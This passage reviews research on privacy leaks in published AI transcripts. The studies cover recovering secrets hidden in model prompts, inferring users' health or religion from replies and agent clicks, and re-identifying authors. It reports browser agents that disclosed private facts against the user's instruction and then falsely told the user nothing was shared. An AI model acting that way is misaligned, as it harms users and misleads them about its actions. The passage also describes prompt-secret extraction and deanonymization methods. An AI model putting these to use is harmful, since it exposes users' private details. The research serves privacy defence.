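The low figures in the last column also reveal the secret, since an attacker can reverse the guesses. Suppose one writer is avoiding "violin" and another is avoiding "copper". The first keeps music out of its story, while the second has no reason to. A guesser looking for the violin story picks the more musical one, and is wrong. Reversed, the guesses on Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 75% of the time, close to the 78% under the milder instruction. For GPT-5.4, the stricter instruction leaked much more, raising the accuracy of reversed guesses from 58% to 91%. Only DeepSeek's figure was close enough to 50%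 for chance to explain the difference. An attacker who did not know which instruction the writer had received would not know whether to reverse the guesses, which limits the use of these results against an unfamiliar product.

When told to avoid all associations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". It set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Nothing in that story suggests a lighthouse, but a reader with all 15 stories could identify its word by elimination.

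All these figures come from a test in which the guesser already has the right word and only has to match it to a story. When the guesser had to name the word without being given it, it found only one of Grok 4's words in 30 trials and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Ordinary words also leaked less. With nouns drawn from a frequency list, such as "panel" and "consumer", accuracy fell from 78% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 66% for Llama 4.

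The leak disappeared in short jokes, where the models mostly told a stock joke. A story requires dozens of choices of setting, character and image, and the secret can influence any of them. Holtzman and West suggest that this happens partly because their prompts contained almost nothing else to write about, and that a longer prompt might weaken the effect, but they did not test this. Real system prompts are usually much longer than theirs, so the story results probably overstate how much a typical product's replies reveal about any one word in its prompt.

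Within two families of models, leakage rose sharply with size. Fairoze and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar trend. In their tests with secret numbers, models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to leak more, but the correlation rests on eight models and is no longer significant if either of two particular models is dropped. They also tested one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at different stages of its training. A reader's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits at the base stage to 1.37 bits at the end, mostly during the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions by example.

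Holtzman and West tried to hide the secret word with a decoy. They told the writer to focus on a second word and not mention that one either. Some of the influence shifted to the decoy, which the guesser could match to stories between 58% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. In free guessing over 75 such stories, the guesser named the real secret 12 times, the decoy nine times and never both for the same story. A decoy thus makes the evidence more ambiguous but doesn't fully hide the secret.

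### Recovering a number from its absence

The experiments on numbers follow what Fairoze and colleagues call an inference game. A model's context contains a secret and an instruction never to reveal it. The attacker must work out the secret from the model's replies to ordinary requests, without asking for it outright. The researchers also made 160 direct attempts on eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and none disclosed the secret.

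The attacker first runs the same model with secrets the attacker has chosen. The main experiment used 1,000 secrets of a given length and collected ten replies to each request for each secret. The attacker then fine-tunes a small language model, called a decoder, to take a reply and output a probability for each digit of the secret behind it. The attacker trains separate decoders for each target model, and each decoder works on any deployment of that model.

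The best attack recovered every two-digit secret on two of the eight models. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets on one model, where a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. It could not reliably recover whole eight-digit secrets, although it always got the first digit right on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues tried 18 requests and reported the most successful one for each model. The requests that worked best asked for lists of random numbers of the same length as the secret, such as 20 random two-digit numbers.

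Those lists work because of what the researchers call suppression. A model that is protecting the number 47 tends not to write 47, even where it would occur by chance. The attacker can learn almost nothing from one list. If the numbers were drawn uniformly from 100 values, any given value would be missing from 82% of lists of 20. But after 25 lists, or 500 numbers, fewer than one of the other 99 values would still be missing on average, so a persistent gap would stand out. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, and the absence of a common number is stronger evidence than the absence of a rare one, so the attacker needs a decoder that has learned what the model's lists normally look like.

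Fairoze and colleagues measured suppression by comparing how often a model wrote its secret number with how often that number would appear by chance. GPT-5.4 wrote it at 31% of the chance rate and Claude Opus 4.6 at 37%. Across the eight models, stronger suppression went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95). Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that do not. Among the three models that leaked most, the ranking by suppression did not match the ranking by leakage.

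Better evidence comes from a test in which the context also held other numbers. The decoder recovered the protected number 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it recovered the unprotected numbers only 1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. If a number's presence in the context were enough, the decoder should have recovered the others too. The rates for the protected number are lower than in the main experiment partly because the decoder had never seen the tested values in training. A real attacker can train on all 100 values.

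The setting made a large difference on some models. When the secret was one line in a file of notes about the user, surrounded by other numbers, recovery fell to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% on GPT-5.4, but it was 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A richer context can therefore mask the secret, as Holtzman and West hoped, but an operator cannot count on this without testing the specific model.

Stricter secrecy instructions made the numbers easier to recover, as they did for GPT-5.4's stories. The decoder got 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right under a long formal policy that forbade output, paraphrase and encoding. It got 43% under the researchers' standard instruction and only 5% under "The secret is {secret}. Keep it private", below the 10% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The decoder had been trained only on the standard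 instruction, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar replies. But the models also suppressed the number far less under the casual wording, which supports the simpler explanation that those replies contained little trace of it. The test also shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the instruction.

### Traces of stored memories

Random digits are convenient for testing, but a user is more likely to worry about a memory such as a pregnancy or a court case. Fairoze and colleagues placed random selections of 15 memories from one invented user's profile in Claude Opus 4.6's context and had the model do routine writing tasks. For each memory, they trained a classifier based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model to tell from the output whether that memory had been in the context.

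For comparison, the researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, to look for memories that the text openly repeated. The trained classifiers scored an advantage of 31.9 points, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.8. The gap was narrower at DeepSeek-R1's false-positive rate of 2.4%, where the classifiers found 14% of the memories and DeepSeek-R1 found about 8%.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity that mentioned four days of leave for court appearances. Both methods detected the memory of that leave. The classifier also correctly reported that the context contained a memory of reading two books on adoption, which the quoted parts of the email don't mention. With a false-positive rate of around 32%, a single correct flag could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

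The classifier detects only whether a particular memory was in the prompt, and the attacker already has the text of that memory. It does not recover unknown details such as a diagnosis or a name. The attacker also trained the classifier on the same user's profile, with the other memories drawn from the same list. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained to detect, say, pregnancy on some users' profiles would also detect it in replies to strangers with quite different lives, which a reader of a public dataset would need it to do.

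### How far this carries to published transcripts

In all these experiments the attacker knew which model had written the replies, and in those on numbers and memories the attacker could also query it at will. Identifying the model is easy when publishers name it, as they often do. An attacker can lose query access, however, because companies withdraw commercial models, although open-weight models remain available indefinitely. xAI retired the two Grok models in May 2026, and requests for them are now silently redirected, so Fairoze and colleagues could not include them in several later tests. Decoders trained on one model partly work on others, so an attacker who can no longer query the original model can train a decoder on a different one.

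Cost does little to protect short secrets. Training a decoder for two-digit numbers cost about $3 in queries for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and about $54 for Claude Opus 4.6. For four-digit numbers, the digit-by-digit version of the attack cost about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The attacker must also know what to look for. A decoder for two-digit secrets cannot return a six-digit one, and it recovers only the number that the model is protecting. A reader of a travel assistant's replies may not know whether the context held a booking code, how long it was, or whether any instruction protected it. Vulnerability also differs by model. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed almost no leakage, or none, for two-digit secrets and none for secrets of four or more digits.

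Most importantly, a reader of a finished transcript cannot choose the requests, and people seldom ask a travel assistant for 20 random numbers. When Fairoze and colleagues used open-ended requests, such as a recipe or a creative paragraph full of figures, the decoders detected no leakage of two-digit secrets on any model. The reader cannot use the digit-by-digit attack at all, because each request depends on the digits already guessed.

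Another of their experiments used 178 real user messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and a secret of one digit, so a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. The researchers deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder based on embeddings still identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One that used only the length of replies was right 41% of the time for GPT-5.4. Accuracy for GPT-5.4 nano was 26%, but that result is shaky because a control trained on shuffled answers reached 16% on the same model. Replies to ordinary questions can therefore carry traces of a secret number that a search for digits would not find.

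The paper doesn't make clear how many replies each guess used. It describes a test case as one prompt and one secret, but it also treats the 178 prompts as a common set of features, which would make sense if each guess pooled the replies to all of them. Pooling would help explain why this test succeeded where single open-ended requests had failed. It would also mean the result applies mainly to secrets that stay the same across many conversations, such as a code in a system prompt, and much less to a fact that affected only one reply. Either way, there were only ten possible secrets.

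An attacker may not always need to train on the target. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* (ICLR 2026) describes an attack that sends harmless queries to a strong model and uses a weaker model as a stand-in for it. With black-box access, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that handle both images and text, and success rose with the number of queries. Success rates of up to 100%, in results that also cover text-only models, required grey-box access, which usually means the attacker sees more than the replies, such as token probabilities. Both figures are best cases, and both require the attacker to be able to query the system that holds the hidden context.

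The risk changes considerably when an attacker has live access to the system. Fairoze and colleagues also show that an attacker who can slip instructions into an AI agent's input can extract a full Social Security number through replies that look harmless. A company that publishes transcripts from a product still in use should consider this attack separately, because withholding the transcripts would not prevent it.

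Replies in the file most deserve a check if the model produced numbers, codes or sample data while real values of the same kind were in its context. A publisher can find these replies by searching the original records for protected values, which an outside reader cannot do. If the same secret was in the context for thousands of them, replacing it in the live system before release makes anything a reader recovers useless.

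## Inferring facts about the user from ordinary replies

Users cannot replace a pregnancy, a religion or a debt the way an operator can replace a secret code before releasing transcripts. An ordinary reply can reveal such facts by repeating what the user said, or by adapting to the user without explaining why, as the recipe with pasteurised cheese did. When the model works as an agent, the links it opens and the options it selects may also reveal facts that its messages leave out.

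### Details that the reply repeats

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often replies in real chat logs repeat users' personal details. The large studies of real conversations look only at what users wrote. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, removed the model's replies before analysing 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) also describes removing the replies from 102,627 conversations that users shared through public links.

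Users' requests suggest where replies are likely to repeat personal details. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector for names, addresses and similar details on user queries from WildChat, and it found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. A translated letter normally keeps the names in the original, and corrected code keeps the email address in its header, so deleting the user's message would leave both in the reply.

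Two studies measured how often replies include personal details, though neither used real chat logs. *Are Chatbots Ready for Privacy-Sensitive Applications?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked to summarise 100 job applicants' cover letters, kept personal details word for word in 57.4% of cases. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users who each held 80 conversations with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its memory, 38.1% of its replies used a personal detail found only in an earlier conversation. Some replies stated the detail or asked the user to confirm it, and others took it for granted. A publisher who compares each reply only with the user's messages in the same conversation would miss these details.

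### Measuring what a reply implies

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested whether replies give away facts that the task did not call for. They wrote ten personas, each with 27 everyday memories such as a shop receipt, a diet or a meeting. For each case, they added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. The model then replied on the user's behalf to one of ten routine messages, most of them about a hotel, a journey or a meal. Excluding implausible combinations such as pregnant men left 950 cases. The privacy results also exclude two pairings of attribute and task in which the reply had to mention something from the sensitive records.

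Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as the recipient and returned up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. It had no list of possible answers and no special training, whereas Fairoze and colleagues had to train their memory classifiers on the same user's profile.

Each case also had a control run, in which the persona's memory lacked the three sensitive records. Suppose a persona avoids beef and lamb, and the guesser suggests gout. If the guesser suggests gout just as often in the control run, where the memory contains no sign of it, the records didn't make the reply more revealing. Huang and colleagues therefore subtracted the guesser's success in the control run from its success in the main run. Without this step, lucky guesses and coincidences in the personas would count as leaks.

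The table shows how often replies stated the attribute and, after the control adjustment, how often the guesser named it within three tries. The privacy instruction told the model not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Stated, no privacy instruction | Inferred, no privacy instruction | Stated, with instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
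| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, the first three models almost never stated the attribute, but the guesser still inferred it in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. The guesser did nearly as well with one guess as with three, with one-guess success rates of 21.0%, 14.6% and 13.0%.

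These are worst-case figures. The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away, because a recipient cannot unlearn what a reply reveals. A published file usually contains one reply to each request. For GPT-6.1-Sol, leaving aside the control adjustment, the rate per reply could be anywhere from about 5%, if only one reply leaked in each leaking case, to about 25%, if all five did. Huang and colleagues also do not report how many of the guesser's other guesses were wrong, so readers cannot judge how far to trust any one guess.

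Short word lists determine whether a reply states a fact about the user or only implies it. The list for diabetes contains "diabetes", "diabetic", "type 1" and "T1D", but not "insulin". The list for Judaism omits "kosher" and "Shabbat", so a reply that asks for a certified kosher meal counts as only implying the user's religion, although most people would find the hint obvious. Searching transcripts for the names of conditions and religions will miss the same replies.

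The paper is inconsistent about what the guesser read. Its formal definition includes both the incoming message and the reply, but the appendix describes a guesser that saw only the reply, as does the prompt printed there. The prompt probably better reflects what the researchers ran. It also matches the situation of a reader when only responses are released.

More reasoning reduced open statements of the attribute much more than it reduced cues. Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol stated the attribute in 18.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.9% at high effort, while the guesser's success rate fell only from 45.8% to 39.8%. With the instruction, the guesser succeeded in 29.4% of cases at low effort, 25.2% at medium and 28.6% at high, so its success rate did not fall steadily with more reasoning.

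Removing the attribute's name from memory did little to prevent leaks. Of the 30 sensitive records, 24 named the attribute. In one test, the researchers deleted only those names. A tax record, for example, no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy instruction in place, the guesser did as well as before (25.3% against 25.2%). Memories that only stated the attribute, such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", leaked less, at 17.8%. Practical details may leak more because they suggest specific requests for the model to make.

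### One reply, cue by cue

One of the personas, Paula Phillips, has type 1 diabetes. A coordinator invites her to a conference in Chicago and asks whether the dates suit her and what the hotel should know. GPT-6.1-Sol drafted her answer without the privacy instruction.

The first item in the draft is Paula's meeting with her manager on the Friday, from 11:30 to 12:30. The meeting clashes with the noon checkout, and it was the only item the reply had to mention. A reader learns that Paula has a job and a manager, which the invitation to a work trip already implied.

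It then asks for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". Since people take insulin almost exclusively for diabetes, this phrase alone is nearly conclusive evidence of the disease, though it doesn't show whether it is type 1 or type 2. A request for a refrigerator alone would be much weaker evidence, because guests also want one for baby milk, snacks and many other medicines. Huang and colleagues recommend asking for the refrigerator without giving the reason.

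The reply also includes a request for a vegetarian breakfast and an explanation that Paula eats eggs and dairy products. This reveals her diet, but nothing else in the reply supports a guess about her religion.

The reply's final requests are for a quiet room, reliable Wi-Fi and a late checkout. In other replies, a request for a quiet room was a sign of insomnia, but this one includes a note that Paula may join the Friday meeting remotely, which explains all three requests.

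The guesser ranked diabetes first and a vegetarian diet second, and made no third guess. In the control run, its only guess for any of the five replies was a vegetarian diet.

Most cues are less decisive than insulin. Non-alcoholic drinks, for example, appeared as a cue for both pregnancy and Islam, so a reader would need another detail, such as pasteurised food or a halal meal, to tell which was more likely.

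### What a privacy instruction changes

In these tests, the instruction made the guesser less successful against all five models, and their replies still met every task requirement at least 90% of the time. Stricter secrecy instructions, however, made the hidden numbers described earlier easier to recover. The difference is probably that those instructions told the model which number to protect, so it avoided that number, while the instruction here named no particular fact.

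A more specific instruction may work better. Kaneko and colleagues told two open-weight assistants not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. With this instruction, an attacker who read the assistants' stored summaries could infer about as much as when the assistants had no access to memory during conversations, and helpfulness ratings did not change. The attacker read summaries of whole conversations, so the result does not directly show how much a published reply would reveal.

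Instructions of this kind only affect replies the model has not yet written, so adding one does not help a publisher with existing transcripts.

### What an agent's choices give away

An agent's transcript also records its actions, which can violate a privacy instruction even when its messages comply. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave browser agents two tasks in a row. On the first website, the agent had to look something up in a record that contained a private fact about the user, such as an occupation or a subscription tier. On the second, it had to choose among several options, including one that matched each possible value of the fact and at least one that was general. Every option completed the task, and the user had told the agent not to tell any website about other accounts or personal details.

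In one scenario, the agent reads on a membership list that the user is minutes secretary of a trade union, then registers the user for a community event. The event's website lets people register through the union or several other organisations, or choose "Continue without an organization". Agents that had read the user's affiliation registered through the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions.

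Across 20 scenarios and six models, agents that had visited the first website chose the option matching the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the fact was different, they chose that same option in 1.2% of sessions. Agents picked a general option in 87.2% of control sessions without the first errand, compared with 31.2% of sessions with it. The matching choices therefore came from what the agents had read, not from a default preference for particular options.

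In 1,383 sessions the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the fact, but it still gave the fact away in 56.7% of them. The agents may have applied the instruction only to what they wrote. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened the guide to the user's Premium plan and then told the user that it had not shared the plan's name with the website. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent ended by falsely assuring the user that it had not disclosed any personal or account details. A publisher therefore has to check an agent's actions rather than rely on its closing message.

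Some facts leaked far more than others. For personal attributes, account settings and links to specific documents or assignments, agents chose the matching option 83 percentage points more often than in the control sessions. For the identity of the user's bank or health provider, the difference was under 3 points. Leakage also depended on the agent's notes. When the first errand required the fact, agents wrote it down in 93.3% of sessions, compared with 25.5% when it didn't. Once the fact was in the notes, agents revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases.

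Unlike most real websites, these were simple and artificial, and each option's label named the fact it would reveal. Less direct traces can also be informative. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer users' traits from the web domains a research agent visited over a week. Demographic traits were the easiest to infer and everyday behaviour the hardest. Releasing an agent's clicks or web addresses can still reveal facts about users, even if their messages and the pages the agent read are removed.

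### Stereotypes, base rates and invented users

A confident guess about a user may reflect the guesser's assumptions more than the text. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no clues about who wrote them, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked for the writer's gender, race, social status, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 answered almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models did guess, they mostly described a well-off, educated, urban White man.

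The prompt asked for a guess, so these rates overstate how often models speculate without being asked. Telling the models to abstain removed nearly all guesses about gender and race, but this doesn't protect anyone from a reader who writes the prompt, because that reader can leave the instruction out.

Such guesses can score well on average and still be very inaccurate for particular groups. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had the open model Llama 3.3 infer the country, gender and age of 1,057 real ChatGPT users from their messages. They first removed messages in which users described themselves. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on a weighted F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. But 66% of the users were men, and the model misclassified half of the women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter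 of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it guessed age wrong for every user aged 45 or over. In its explanations, the model treated technical topics as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. A model with only the replies would have less of the user's own language and would probably rely even more on the topic.

Replies can also contain the model's own assumptions about the user. When Kaneko and colleagues ran their assistants without memory, 10.9% of replies mentioned a personal attribute that had no basis in the information available to the assistant. Panda and colleagues found a weaker effect in three models. Each model's ordinary answer was slightly closer to the answer it gave when told the user had the gender it would have guessed. A reader who concludes from a reply that the user is a man may only be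 recovering the model's guess.

The leak rates from *InferPriv* are also limited because the users were invented. Their memories contained three clear records of one condition among 30 entries, while a real user's memories may be vaguer or mix several conditions. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) offer some reassurance about simulated users in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, where 240 synthetic conversations disclosed about as much overall as real counselling transcripts. However, people may tell a chatbot different things than they would tell a counsellor, and similar amounts of disclosure do not guarantee similar details.

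Real assistants hold sensitive material. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of the conversations they studied, and estimated that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request.

### What a wrong inference can cost

A release can cause harm even when the inferences drawn from it are wrong. In the earlier example of pasteurised cheese, most people who received the cue did not have the condition, but an employer or insurer who acted on it would treat them all as if they did. The people wrongly included might never find out, and to correct the mistake they would usually have to reveal the truth about themselves.

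Staying silent may not protect users either. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users often left a wrong detail uncorrected, and the assistant then recorded it and inferred it again. When users declined to discuss a subject such as health insurance, the assistant's next inference leaned towards the more sensitive answer, in this case that they had none. This exposed users who had no insurance and was wrong about the others.

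A reader can also interpret a cue correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. If a later reply adapts to a diagnosis that no doctor made, its cues suggest an illness the user does not have.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed on average, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences misrepresented the person, and others correctly identified something the person wanted hidden. Participants were much more willing to let the chatbot's provider make and use such inferences than to let advertisers or other companies' apps do so. The researchers did not ask about publishing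 the histories, which would let any of these parties draw the same inferences.

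## Linking conversations and naming their authors

An inference about a debt or an illness can do much more harm once somebody knows who it is about. Identifying the person behind a set of transcripts usually takes two steps. The first, linking, groups the conversations that one person wrote. The second, re-identification, matches that group to a real name or a known account.

Linking conversations requires only the transcripts. If three conversations mention the same village, the same rare allergy and the same half-built boat, a reader can infer that they probably share an author. A publisher who labels conversations with a stable user number has already linked them. Re-identification also requires outside information about the same person, such as a provider's account records, a staff page or a published article. One detailed conversation may be enough to identify someone, but a linked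 group gives an attacker more details to search for.

### Matching conversations to known accounts

Some companies sell anonymous access to AI models by forwarding customers' prompts to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic without the customers' names or IP addresses. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise people who had previously used its service under their own accounts. The paper's benchmark, PromptAnonBench, contains only the users' messages from two collections of real conversations.

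WildChat supplied 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users. SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, supplied 3,989 from 146 users. The median conversation is 45 words long in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. WildChat identifies a user by a combination of IP address and browser details, so somebody with two devices may count as two users. In SWE-Chat, a user is a GitHub account or, if no account is available, a code repository. The researchers removed GitHub usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the SWE-Chat messages.

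The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the provider's records. They used a Google embedding model to turn each conversation into a vector. In the simplest version of the attack, the provider finds the earlier conversation whose vector is closest to the anonymous one's and attributes both to the same user. Because many anonymous users have no earlier record, the provider treats the author as unknown if the match falls below a confidence threshold.

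Pham and colleagues count a known user as re-identified if the attack correctly attributes at least one of that user's anonymous conversations. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users who have at least one conversation wrongly attributed to a known user. When this rate was 10%, the attacks re-identified about 50% to 75% of known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of known WildChat users. Random guessing re-identified no more than 5% of known users in SWE-Chat and 1% in WildChat.

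The SWE-Chat result comes from about 30 known users, compared with roughly 500 to 1,500 for WildChat. The programmers also had about four times as many conversations each, which gave the attack more chances to succeed at least once. They probably returned to the same projects, and deleting a repository's name does not hide what its software does. In both collections, the attack worked less well when the known conversations were older. Adding history did not reliably help, because it also added candidate users.

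The researchers also tried to group the anonymous conversations by author without account records. They scored the groups with BCubed, which gives each conversation a precision (the share of its group that the same person wrote) and a recall (the share of that person's conversations that are in the group). Suppose someone wrote four conversations, and the method groups three of them with one by a stranger. For each of those three, precision and recall are both 75%. The BCubed F-score combines the average precision and average recall over all conversations. It reached about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for trivial groupings such as putting every conversation in one group. Groups of this quality give an investigator useful leads but contain many errors.

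Rewriting the messages before the attack hardly changed how many users it re-identified. StyleRemix pushed every message towards the same formal style. A scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous-access service, replaced names, organisations, projects and places with placeholders and removed catchphrases and unusual punctuation. The researchers' own defence, PromptEmbad, leaves the messages intact and appends text that misleads the embedding model about the subject. It lowered the grouping scores more than the other defences, but an attacker who knew to look for the added text could get round it. DP-MLM, which replaces words at random under a very loose differential-privacy guarantee, still left about 40% to 50% of SWE-Chat users re-identifiable and made their conversations unintelligible. All these defences must disguise every one of a user's conversations, because a single undisguised conversation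 is enough for the attack.

The failure of the style defences suggests that identification depends heavily on subject matter. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) reach a different conclusion, using 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. When the true author was certain to be among the candidates, their best system picked the right one 64% of the time. Automatic paraphrasing cut this to 43%, which they take as proof that identity lies in word choice. However, 43% is still over 400 times the chance rate, and a user's vocabulary includes the names of whatever that user keeps asking about. Pham and colleagues removed duplicate conversations, but Patel and colleagues list no such step, so their system may have recognised some users by their reused templates. The system was much weaker when the author might not be among the candidates. With the threshold set so that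 false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, both rates were at least 38%.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymous service and the provider has records of 1,000 of them. An attack with the WildChat rates correctly matches 10% of the known users, or 100 people. It also wrongly matches 10% of the other 9,000, or 900 people. Only one match in ten is correct, and the provider can't tell from the list which ones are.

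Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give the general formula for precision, the share of an attack's matches that are correct:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match in the attacker's records. TPR is the share of those people the attack matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of people without a true match whom the attack matches anyway. The example leaves out FMR and uses 10% for each of π, TPR and FPIR, which gives a precision of 10%.

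The result depends heavily on π. If the provider had records of 9,000 of the 10,000 people, and the rates held with so many more candidates, the attack would produce 900 correct matches and 100 false ones. An employer that knows every transcript came from its own staff has no unknown users and only has to tell its employees apart.

A provider with records of only 1,000 people could set a stricter threshold. For 90% of its matches to be right, it could accept no more than 11 false matches alongside the 100 correct ones, a false acceptance rate of about 0.12%. But a stricter threshold would also reject some of the correct matches.

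Alternatively, the provider could check each match against a detail the attack had not used. Suppose the account records include a home town, and the transcripts mention that town for 80% of correct matches and 2% of false ones. Keeping only the matches where the town agrees would leave 80 correct and 18 false, so about 82% would be right. As with cues in a reply, the detail has to be independent of the evidence already used. A shared hobby or profession would add little, because the attack already looks for similar conversations. Several linked conversations on different subjects would be more convincing if each pointed to the same account.

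### Finding the author on the web

A member of the public has no account records but can search the web. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent with web search looked for publications matching each project. The agent gave its highest confidence rating to matches for seven transcripts. Li compared each of these transcripts with the matching publication and accepted six matches. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a joint paper may only narrow the interviewee down to one of its authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

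Four other papers report attempts to identify the participants in the same interviews: the one by Lermen and colleagues, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *AGENTDOXX* by Wen and Li (2026), and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026).

| Study | Interviews attacked | Matches accepted | Precision | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
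| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 6 of 7 | Read each transcript against the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 9 of 11 | Judged each match by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Not reported | Required several cues and supporting public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Not reported | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |
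| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 | Not reported | Required verifiable evidence for a person or small group |

None of these researchers had a list of the interviewees' real names, so their precision figures are judgments. Repeating the search removes unstable guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake three times. The counts for the full dataset amount to 3% or 4% of interviews. Wen and Li confirmed a larger share among scientists, whose projects often lead to public papers. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

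Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check each identification. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The success rate is probably lower for people who hide their identity than for these users, who had made theirs public.

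In a larger test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Comparing embeddings alone found 4.4% of them at 99% precision. When language models also examined the 100 closest candidates and checked the best one in detail, the figure rose to 45.1%. Further evidence of this kind can overcome a poor base rate. In a test on Reddit histories, the researchers calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a similar attack would still find about 9% of those users at 90% precision.

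The same approach may not work as well on prompts. Pham and colleagues had language models reorder their candidate matches, but early results did not improve. A forum history can contain hundreds of comments, while half of the WildChat conversations have 45 words or fewer. Lermen and colleagues also found that matching works better with more shared detail. When they matched people across Reddit's film forums at 90% precision, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

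Wen and Li obtained known answers differently. They built their test collection, AgentDoxx, from 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's interviews, using facts from those pages but no names. Agents then tried to identify the interviewees, with the forum excluded from their search results, and software compared their answers with the real names.

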